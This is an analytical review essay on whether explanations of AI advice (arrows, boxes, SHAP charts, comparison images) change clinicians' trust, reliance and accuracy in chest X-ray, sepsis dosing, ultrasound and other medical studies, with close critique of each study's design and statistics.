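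Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred short explanations that showed only the few most important inputs, although 18 also wanted to see more than one kind of explanation at once. A developer could satisfy both preferences by showing a brief attribution on the main screen and putting the other explanations one click away.

### What the reviews count

Three systematic or scoping reviews have counted studies of explanations and clinicians' attitudes. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, searched for studies up to March 2023. Ud Din and colleagues covered medical imaging up to November 2025. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, searched up to May 2025 and excluded studies with fewer than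 30 participants.

| Review | Studies of trust or related attitudes | Raised | Mixed | No effect found | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 73% of the studies found that explanations improved clinicians' attitudes, compared with 40% in the review by Jackson and colleagues. The reviews cover different subjects and define attitudes differently, but the size of the studies may also be part of the reason. Of all 51 studies in the imaging review, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. Small studies give erratic results, and researchers may be more likely to publish the encouraging ones.

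The better imaging studies also report more mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of AI advice on breast cancer and found that the extra detail made the advice harder to understand and had no effect on trust. Another surveyed 97 clinicians and found high trust in heat maps, but this kind of survey can't show that the heat maps caused the trust.

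Several positive results in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues have similar problems. In one study, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI if they considered its results explainable. Explanations might create trust, or people who already like a tool might find it easier to understand. Another study reports neither how many clinicians took part nor exactly how it measured their trust. The studies that found no increase are just as uneven, with samples ranging from two physicians to 223. Rosenbacke and colleagues call one of these three null results inconclusive in their discussion, so there may be only two clear ones.

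The mixed results suggest that a bad explanation can be worse than none. A review by Rosenbacke and colleagues concludes that confusing or contradictory explanations can reduce trust. It also describes a study of 24 physicians and pharmacists, who skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the patient, and sometimes used explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

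An explanation can also lower trust for a good reason. In two of the three studies where Jackson and colleagues found a decrease in trust, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so the clinicians were right to become more doubtful. A review should not count those two studies as failures, because explanations are supposed to make clinicians doubt incorrect advice.

### When the advice is always right

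If a study shows doctors only good advice, any increase in trust looks like an improvement. In Brown and colleagues' study, the model correctly identified all five patients as high risk, so participants had no bad prediction to reject. The patient in AI Med Predict was fictional and had no outcome, so the score was neither right nor wrong.

The blood experiment measured reliance, but its averages combine reliance on good advice with reliance on bad advice. Suppose a doctor would order two units of blood and the AI advises four. The average weight of advice was 0.50 with the result alone, which would move her to 3 units, and 0.73 with the full explanation, which would move her to about 3.5. The explanation would therefore reduce her error from 1 unit to about 0.5 if the patient needs four units, but increase it from 1 unit to about 1.5 if the patient needs only two.

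To test whether an explanation helps doctors spot a tool's mistakes, researchers must include cases in which the advice is wrong and report the results for those cases separately. Only 13 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

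## Chest X-ray experiments on who gives the advice and how it is explained

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians correct and wrong advice on chest X-rays, and varied whether it seemed to come from an AI or a human radiologist. Two later experiments tested explanations on the same eight patient cases, so the three experiments are unusually easy to compare.

### CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson

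The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all working in the United States or Canada. Internal and emergency medicine physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Most participants were early in their careers, with an average of six years' experience.

Each physician saw the eight X-rays online, with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were correct. The other two, chosen at random for each physician, were plausible mistakes, such as a lung nodule in a patient who really had a broken rib.

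Human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers told some physicians, chosen at random, that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and told the rest that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing "on par with experts in the field".

After each case, physicians accepted or rejected the diagnosis. They also answered four questions on a scale of 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of the four answers is the quality rating.

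| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, wrong advice compared with correct | 1.00 lower | 0.40 lower |
| Quality rating, AI label compared with human label | 0.53 lower | 0.22 lower (not significant) |
| Accuracy, wrong advice compared with correct | 40 points lower | 38 points lower |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one of the two | 44% | 41% |
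| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |

The last three rows imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. The label made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group.

When the advice was wrong, Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with it as a correct answer, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. Their accuracy figures therefore measure whether physicians accepted the advice, and somewhat overstate how well physicians diagnosed the cases.

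The physicians also never read the X-rays without advice, so some might have made the same mistakes alone. Wrong advice did the most damage in two cases where the problem was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often miss problems. Physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis in those cases may have trusted the advice too much or may not have seen the problem.

### Ratings and decisions

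Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI. Gaube and colleagues found no significant evidence that this lower opinion led them to reject more of CHEST-AI's advice, whether right or wrong. However, the margins of error are wide enough to include a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, so the study may have missed a moderate effect of the AI label.

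The researchers suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that radiologists gave the answers they thought they should give. Another possible explanation is that two of the four questions ask about the source in general, and a radiologist can agree that a patient has pneumonia while still not wanting CHEST-AI in her department. Whatever the reason, a hospital that surveyed these radiologists would have expected them to resist the AI's advice more than they did.

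Physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so many of those who accepted bad advice may have had doubts about it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a tool could make use of those doubts by showing the certainty of its advice. They also suggest that giving AI advice only on request might reduce overreliance, because doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague.

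Wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists even when they form their own opinion first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study of six breast radiologists, in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's advice on mammograms. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after making their own assessment, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). These percentages are rough because the study had only six readers.

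### Arrows on the X-ray

Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) ran a second experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They kept the two labels but made all the advice correct. For half of each physician's cases, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray, which the researchers treated as the explanation, pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

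The table gives the average differences for six of the eight cases, with p-values in brackets. It excludes one normal X-ray, which had no abnormality for arrows to mark, and another that lost its arrows to a technical fault.

| | Internal and emergency physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, arrows instead of none | +5.7 points (0.042) | +3.4 points (0.120) |
| Accuracy, AI label instead of human | +4.2 points (0.129) | +3.2 points (0.155) |
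| Quality rating, arrows instead of none | +0.24 (0.011) | +0.11 (0.195) |
| Quality rating, AI label instead of human | −0.04 (0.645) | +0.02 (0.812) |
| Confidence, arrows instead of none | No more than 0.10 either way (0.280) | No more than 0.10 either way (0.202) |
| Confidence, AI label instead of human | +0.06 (0.497) | +0.32 (below 0.0001) |

The arrows significantly improved accuracy and quality ratings only among physicians who were not radiologists. Gaube and colleagues offer two explanations. Radiologists were already right so often that they had little room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case. They may also not have needed the arrows, because they could tell where to look from the written findings, whereas an emergency physician may find an arrow easier to follow than a radiologist's description.

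However, the experiment gives little evidence that the two groups really differed. Their accuracy rose by 5.7 and 3.4 points, and the difference between these gains is smaller than its uncertainty. The researchers recruited fewer physicians than planned, which makes the comparison between the groups especially weak.

According to the paper's summary, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but its results show almost no difference (0.03 points, p = 0.771). In the main analysis of accuracy, which combines both groups of physicians, the AI label roughly doubled the odds that a physician accepted the correct diagnosis when the advice came without arrows (odds ratio 2.10). With arrows, the analysis implies an odds ratio of only about 1.2. The label may have mattered mainly when physicians had no arrow to check, although the difference between the two odds ratios could be due to chance.

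Surprisingly, radiologists were more confident when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists expect an AI to examine the image differently than they do, so its agreement seems like independent confirmation. The very small p-value for this result probably overstates the evidence, because it is about what a test would give if each radiologist's six answers came from six different people. In the main analysis, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, the AI label raised confidence by 0.19 points across all physicians, just short of statistical significance.

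Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report that professional radiologists treat their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. This is a mistake because the same blurred shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the AI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

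### When all the advice is correct

In the 2023 experiment, measuring accuracy was the same as measuring acceptance of the advice. The arrows could have raised the score either by helping physicians see the disease for themselves or by making the advice look more convincing.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice. They wanted to test an ideal tool that almost never fails, and worried that one or two errors in eight cases would make physicians dismiss the source as incompetent. Their reasoning is fair, but without wrong advice the experiment shows only how arrows affect underreliance.

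The researchers argue that these physicians would also have accepted wrong advice if they had received any. Their evidence is that acceptance of correct advice without arrows did not differ significantly between their two experiments (p = 0.09). This is weak support, because two groups can accept correct advice equally often and still differ in how well they spot errors.

Comparing the two experiments suggests why radiologists gave the AI lower ratings in 2021. For correct advice without arrows, the AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first experiment, where physicians also saw errors, and 5.28 in the second, where they did not. The human radiologist's ratings were almost identical (5.28 and 5.26). The researchers conclude that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. They found no difference in attitudes to AI between the samples that would explain the result, but they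 did not randomly assign physicians to the two experiments.

The arrows were also more accurate than many real explanations, since a senior radiologist placed them and other radiologists checked that they always pointed at the right spot. A real model's heat map may highlight the wrong area.

### Marked regions and comparison images

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, 132 radiologists and 88 internal and emergency physicians in the United States read the same eight cases with help from a fictional AI called ChestAId. The experiment ran between April and September 2022. As in 2021, six pieces of advice were correct and two were wrong.

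Physicians first looked at the X-ray alone, then saw the AI's findings, its diagnosis and a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. A randomly chosen group also saw a "local" explanation, which was a box around the part of the image behind the diagnosis. The rest saw a "global" explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the diagnosed disease with a note that the patient's image looked similar.

| | Boxes | Comparison images |
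|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did clearly better with boxes when the advice was correct, but did badly with either explanation when it was wrong. The small difference between the two explanations after wrong advice could easily be chance. Scores after wrong advice were much lower than in 2021, possibly because physicians now had to give the correct diagnosis to score, not just disagree with the advice.

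Every physician received one explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than no explanation. The boxes might look good only because the comparison images were unhelpful or even harmful.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the AI's or diverged from it. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was correct or wrong. They interpret it as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes could increase overreliance.

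This interpretation goes further than the data support. Simple trust combines agreement with speed, and when the advice was wrong, physicians were wrong about equally often with both explanations, so the difference in simple trust in those cases must come largely from speed. Faster agreement doesn't necessarily mean less checking, because a physician can take in a box at a glance but has to study a second X-ray before comparing it with the first.

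Simple trust is a measure of behaviour, but physicians also rated how useful the advice was and how confident they felt. These ratings did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. A developer who used them to choose between the two displays would have missed a 7.5-point gap in accuracy.

The benefit of boxes also varied with the AI's stated confidence. For physicians who were not radiologists, boxes worked better than comparison images only when confidence was high, while for radiologists they did so only when it was low. The statistical evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The researchers had also drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice and chosen less typical comparison images for low-confidence advice, so physicians may have responded to the pictures and ignored the confidence percentage.

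### Too much reliance or too little

Two newer studies suggest that underreliance may be a greater danger than the overreliance seen in these experiments. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The session without AI provided a baseline that the chest X-ray experiments lacked.

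Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice, and that people tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced this underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding, but didn't save reading time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

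The results conflict less than they seem to, because the total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the *Radiology* experiment, physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in 148 of 1,306 cases with correct advice (11%) and in 322 of 429 cases with wrong advice (75%). About a quarter of the advice was wrong, so most of the errors followed wrong advice. If the same physicians used an AI that was wrong in only 5% of cases, they would make about 108 errors after correct advice and 38 after wrong advice in 1,000 cases, and underreliance would be the bigger problem.

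That calculation assumes physicians would treat the better AI's advice the same way, which they might not. It also counts all errors equally, although missing a collapsed lung is worse than misnaming a mild infection.

### Radiologists compared with other physicians

In a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, expertise protected radiologists only a little from wrong advice. They accepted about half of it, and 28% of them accepted both wrong diagnoses. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would accept the wrong advice.

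Experience mattered more in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. The 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, to establish its credibility. They then read 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists graded only 19.8% of those 12 correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. All three groups graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led even the very experienced radiologists to check less.

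Physicians who know less about reading images also have more to gain from correct advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude in their review that experts may benefit less from AI than other clinicians, though the findings conflict. In the 2023 experiment, internal medicine and emergency physicians given AI-labelled advice with arrows were right 87% of the time, compared with 88% for radiologists given human-labelled advice without arrows.

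That could matter on nights and weekends, when hospital physicians often have to read X-rays without a radiologist. But those physicians are also the most likely to accept incorrect advice, and it may be morning before anyone else looks at the image. A hospital buying a tool for them would need to know its error rate on their patients more urgently than a radiology department would.

### What an "AI" label tells a doctor

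An emergency physician would normally ask a specialist like Dr. Johnson for help. If physicians deferred to a specialist's authority, non-radiologists should have accepted more advice when it was labeled as Dr. Johnson's than when it was labeled as CHEST-AI's. In the 2021 experiment, the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. In the 2023 experiment, they accepted slightly more advice labeled as the AI's, though that could be chance.

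This doesn't show that authority has no effect on doctors, because the researchers told everyone that the source performed as well as experts, which left little for the specialist's title to add. Every physician received both that performance claim and a named source with the advice, so the experiments can't show how much either one persuaded them.

In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described AI as a "second opinion" rather than an authority. Several said that they look at the X-ray, form a diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the image to examine any disagreement. This is a good routine, but the physicians in the 2021 experiment saw the X-ray and the advice together, so they didn't have to form a diagnosis first.

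Gaube and colleagues did not describe CHEST-AI as FDA-cleared or say that a hospital had chosen it, so their experiment did not test the effect of approval or endorsement. Radiologists who rated CHEST-AI lower might have rated a cleared product higher. But clearance might not have changed which diagnoses they accepted, just as the adviser's label did not.

Some newer work on source labels involves lay people. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 46 members of the public judged whether X-rays showed fractures, with advice attributed to an AI or to trained radiologists. People who can't read an X-ray have to judge the adviser, so their responses to a label may be a poor guide to those of physicians, who can also check the image.

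## Sepsis prescribing and fetal ultrasound: explanations and observed behaviour

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis and to say what they thought of the AI's explanations. The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict their doses well.

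### Choosing doses for patients with sepsis

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best combination for a given patient, and practice varies widely. The experiment can therefore show whether advice changed what doctors prescribed, but not whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

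The advice came from the AI Clinician, a real model that had used the records of 17,083 intensive care patients to learn which doses tended to lead to survival. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose a dose of each drug for the next hour. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, each with different patients, and the researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

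The table shows how far the average dose differed from the dose doctors chose with the patient's data alone, with p-values in brackets.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (0.872) | 0.04 (0.201) |
| AI's doses | 90 (0.002) | 0.05 (0.010) |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 (0.007) | 0.05 (0.002) |

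The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and the explanation made no detectable difference to the size of the change. The shifts probably overstate the influence of all three kinds of information. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, so some of each shift comes from doctors who would have prescribed different doses anyway.

The results are also weak evidence that doctors prefer an AI's advice to their colleagues' example, because the AI's doses differed from the colleagues' and doctors saw a single dose from the AI but a range of doses from their colleagues.

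The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group. A doctor could see why the model had put her patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should get more vasopressor and less fluid, which is what she would want to know. Several doctors also complained that the listed measurements made little medical sense.

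The SHAP chart in the blood-ordering experiment did increase doctors' reliance, perhaps because it showed which data the recommended amount itself was based on. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons for their null result. The AI's dose alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or doctors may have formed an early habit of using or skipping the explanation. Doctors averaged 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so they probably didn't study it for long.

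### Rated usefulness and actual doses

After the experiment, trainees gave the explanations 2.22 out of 5 for usefulness, and consultants gave them 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's doses matched the AI's when the doctor saw an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by what clinicians say about them.

That is good advice, but the missing correlation doesn't show that doctors misjudged the explanations. A doctor might rate an explanation highly because it convinced her that the AI had overlooked something, and therefore ignore the recommended dose. Another might find the explanation useless but prescribe almost exactly what the AI suggested because she had already decided to. If the researchers divided the cases evenly, each doctor also saw only about three explanations, too few to measure her adherence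 precisely.

The same group found a similar mismatch in a more realistic setting. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), 19 intensive care doctors treated mannequins in a simulated ward while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. A screen showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctors rated explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale of 0 to 4, much more favourably than in the first experiment, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how often they looked at it. With 19 people, only a correlation above about 0.45 would have been statistically significant, so a moderate link may still exist.

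General opinions of AI were no better at predicting behaviour. In the 2023 experiment, doctors who were enthusiastic about AI beforehand followed its suggested doses only slightly more closely, and the correlations, at about 0.08, could be due to chance. Years of experience also made little or no difference.

The doctors also rated how important different kinds of evidence would be to their use of such a system, giving randomised trials 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence 3.01. Hendrix's choice experiment also found a preference for trials, but the gap here is surprisingly small, perhaps because these doctors didn't have to choose between the two.

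### Accepting part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) looked for partial reliance, such as when a doctor follows advice on one drug but not another. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians at an American hospital system to think aloud. They used a version of the AI Clinician trained on newer records, and chose four patients for whom its recommendation differed from what doctors most often did.

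Every clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw the AI's written recommendation, and for the third they also saw a SHAP chart. For the fourth, they saw a chart comparing five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it. The researchers varied which patient came first, but always presented the versions of the AI in this order. Clinicians chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain each drug.

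The SHAP chart improved clinicians' opinions of the AI. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with the chart 0.83 points more useful than the written recommendation alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. However, they fully agreed with the AI's recommendations about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. They had chosen the same treatment as the AI 33% of the time without seeing its advice. With 24 decisions per version, the difference between 33% and 42% is about two decisions.

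The clinicians' behaviour in the recordings varied much more than the agreement rate suggests. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Unaffected by the AI | Changed to match the AI fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the advice | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated with it | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Took it or left it | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
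| Always accepted some of it | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

About 30 of the 72 decisions matched the AI's recommendation, but by this count clinicians changed their plan to match it in only 12. In many of the other matches, they would probably have chosen the same treatment anyway.

The largest group negotiated. One clinician began by following a recommendation to start vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another didn't object to the recommended vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first, and would start it within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. The AI influenced the first clinician and may have influenced the second, but neither followed its plan exactly. Weight of advice would also not capture a decision to follow the advice later.

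The groups didn't divide by seniority. Both clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. Several participants said they would decide whether to trust such a tool based on the evidence behind it, before using it. One said a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes would make it "kind of useful".

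### Estimating gestational age from an ultrasound image

Unlike the sepsis prescribing task, the task in Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' (2025) *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* had a known correct answer. Nine British sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated how many weeks pregnant a woman was from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. They did this for 65 images, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation, with at least a day between sessions.

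The model compares parts of the new image with parts of the images it was trained on. Its explanation showed the sonographer these training images, with boxes and heat maps marking the areas that looked alike. The explanation amounted to saying that this fetus looks like one of 30 weeks because this part of its head resembles the same part in a 30-week fetus.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
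|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimates (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (out of 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (out of 5) | | 2.50 | 3.10 |

Seeing the model's prediction cut participants' average error by a third. Adding the explanation had no statistically significant effect on error, reliance or trust, although confidence rose slightly and trust, if anything, fell.

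Nicolson and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if a participant moves towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own first estimate, and doesn't move towards it otherwise. This avoids an arbitrary line between right and wrong estimates, but it doesn't account for how far she moves. If her first estimate was 20 days out and the model's was 9, moving one day towards the model's counts as appropriate even though she is still 19 days out.

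The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it than by using their own judgement, even when they had its explanation. They had good reason to defer to it, since none of them had trained to judge gestational age by eye. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and a model may help them less with that work.

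### Ten people, ten responses

Individual results varied widely around the average improvement of 1.4 days between the second and third sessions. Six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues also give enough detail to show how reliance changed for five of the ten.

| Estimates within the model's range, before and after the explanation | Change in error (days) | What the participant said about the explanations |
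|---|---|---|
| 49% to 98% | −7.1 | They showed where the model was looking and increased trust |
| 29% to 37% | −7.1 | They suggested where to look, but were sometimes completely wrong |
| 100% to 100% | −1.1 | They helped |
| 100% to 100% | +0.4 | Proof of accuracy would have been explanation enough |
| 97% to 69% | +4.4 | They removed any interest in the model's opinion |

The last participant stopped revealing the model's predictions in the third session. The predictions were better than most people's own estimates, so losing interest in them was a disadvantage.

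Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their error more, with a correlation of 0.74. This seems to differ from the sepsis result, perhaps because Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with gains in accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues compared them with how close doctors' doses came to the AI's. Clinicians may have some idea of whether an explanation improved their work even if their ratings don't show how closely they followed the advice. With only ten participants, though, the true correlation could be much weaker.

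Participants rated their comfort with using models like this one in their own practice at 4.30 out of 5 before the study and 3.50 after it (p = 0.046). The explanations may have put them off, as some of their comments suggest. But Nicolson and colleagues asked the question only before the first session and after the last, so the predictions, or the experience of judging almost 200 images by eye, could equally have caused the fall.

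The fixed order causes a similar problem for every comparison between the second and third sessions. By the time participants saw an explanation, they had judged the same images twice and used the model once. Their estimates could have improved with practice or worsened with boredom. No group repeated the second session, without explanations, for comparison.

The small sample also leaves the average effect uncertain. Comparing each participant's results with and without the explanation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better with it to 1.7 days worse, which includes a benefit large enough to matter.

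*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a newer study of AI-assisted decisions in general, used the same three steps and found a similar average result. Participants' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the prediction and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while their confidence rose during the experiment. The order of the steps has the same weakness as in the earlier study.

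### An interpretable tool in nephrology and obstetrics

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomising it. They tested AICare, a tool they had built and installed in Chinese hospitals. It shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time and which measurements contributed to it, along with a summary written by a language model.

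The 16 participants were doctors, nurses and trainees, 13 of them in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics. Each assessed five patients using AICare and five using the same kind of records without AI. The nephrology staff predicted whether a patient with kidney failure would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth in women expecting more than one baby.

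Participants' confidence in their judgements rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare (p = 0.018). Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.619). The accuracy data are too limited to show whether the added confidence was misplaced. They come from only eight people at one hospital, who together made 40 judgements in each condition and got 29 right with AICare and 25 without it.

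Accuracy appeared to rise from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians in this group and to fall from 73% to 60% among the three junior ones, but neither change was statistically significant. The junior and senior labels are also doubtful, because Zhu, Sui and colleagues define junior clinicians as those with up to five years' experience, and only one of the eight participants they list fits that definition.

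The rise in confidence can't be attributed to AICare's explanations, because the comparison was with no AI. Participants might have become just as confident with a risk score alone. The interviews show how differently clinicians can react to seeing a model's reasons. One doctor said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and a hormone she didn't usually focus on had "opened up my thinking". A senior colleague distrusted the tool because it gave a blood marker more weight than she thought it deserved.

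### No effect or opposite effects

Average accuracy stays the same if an explanation affects nobody, but also if it makes half of a group four days more accurate and the other half four days less accurate. A useless explanation can be left out, but one that helps some clinicians and misleads others needs a better design, or training in how to use it.

The sepsis results suggest that the explanation had little effect, rather than pushing some doctors towards the AI's dose and others back to their own. Doctors' doses shifted by almost the same amount with and without the explanation, for both drugs. Opposing effects should have made the shifts more varied, but their standard deviation with the explanation was lower for fluid (60 ml per hour, compared with 83 without it) and the same for vasopressor. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the variation may partly reflect differences between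 patients.

When a recommended dose was higher than doctors usually chose, their prescriptions varied more, which suggests that some followed the recommendation and others resisted it. But Nagendran and colleagues found the same pattern when doctors saw only other doctors' doses, so the AI's explanation can't be the cause.

In the recordings by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations moved clinicians both toward and away from the AI's advice. One clinician who wanted to restart vasopressors saw from the comparison of treatments that few doctors had done so, and gave fluids as the AI advised. Another rejected the AI's advice because they couldn't understand why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. An unchanged agreement rate could easily hide cases like these, although two examples can't show how common they are.

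The ultrasound study provides the strongest evidence that explanations can have opposite effects on different people. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, or from about 32 matching estimates to 64, which is too large a change to be luck. Another's agreement fell by 28 percentage points. Both attributed the change to the explanations.

Even so, some of the differences Nicolson and colleagues observed would probably have arisen anyway. Their published figures imply that the participants with the largest errors in the second session tended to improve most in the third, with a correlation of about 0.8. People who have an unusually bad session often do better in the next one, whatever they are shown. Participants who already copied the model had almost no room to improve. The standard deviation of participants' average errors also fell from 6.6 days to 4.2 in the third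 session, although we might have expected it to rise if the explanations had made participants' errors diverge.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by having each clinician work with and without explanations twice, in random order, which none of these four experiments did. If the same clinicians benefit both times, then clinicians really do differ in how much explanations help them.

For now, a hospital would struggle to tell which clinicians should see explanations. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would do better with them. Letting clinicians turn explanations off seems a sensible compromise, since those who found them helpful generally improved. But it wouldn't protect everyone. The participant whose error increased most wrote that it had been interesting to see how the AI reached its estimates, and so might not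 have turned the explanations off.

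## What explanations do when the AI is wrong

An explanation could still be a useful safeguard even if it doesn't change average accuracy. A doctor who sees that a tool reached its diagnosis for a bad reason can reject the diagnosis before it harms anyone. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that clinicians increasingly review an AI's output instead of making the first judgement themselves, often with little idea of how the AI reached it. Many physicians in the chest X-ray experiments accepted wrong diagnoses.

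### How a bad reason could expose bad advice

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Deasy and colleagues developed it using many variables from patient records, without first selecting the sensible ones. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted death. The pattern held in the old records, but the model could become badly wrong if priests began visiting at different times. A doctor who saw "priest's visit" at the top of a SHAP chart would have good reason to doubt the prediction. But no doctor was using this model on patients, so the example shows what people can find when they examine a model at length, which may be more than a doctor would notice on a busy ward.

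The argument has influenced regulators. The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. US law also exempts some software from FDA review, partly because clinicians can check its reasoning.

This safeguard works only if the explanation reflects what the model actually used, the clinician understands it, and the model's mistake is visible in it.

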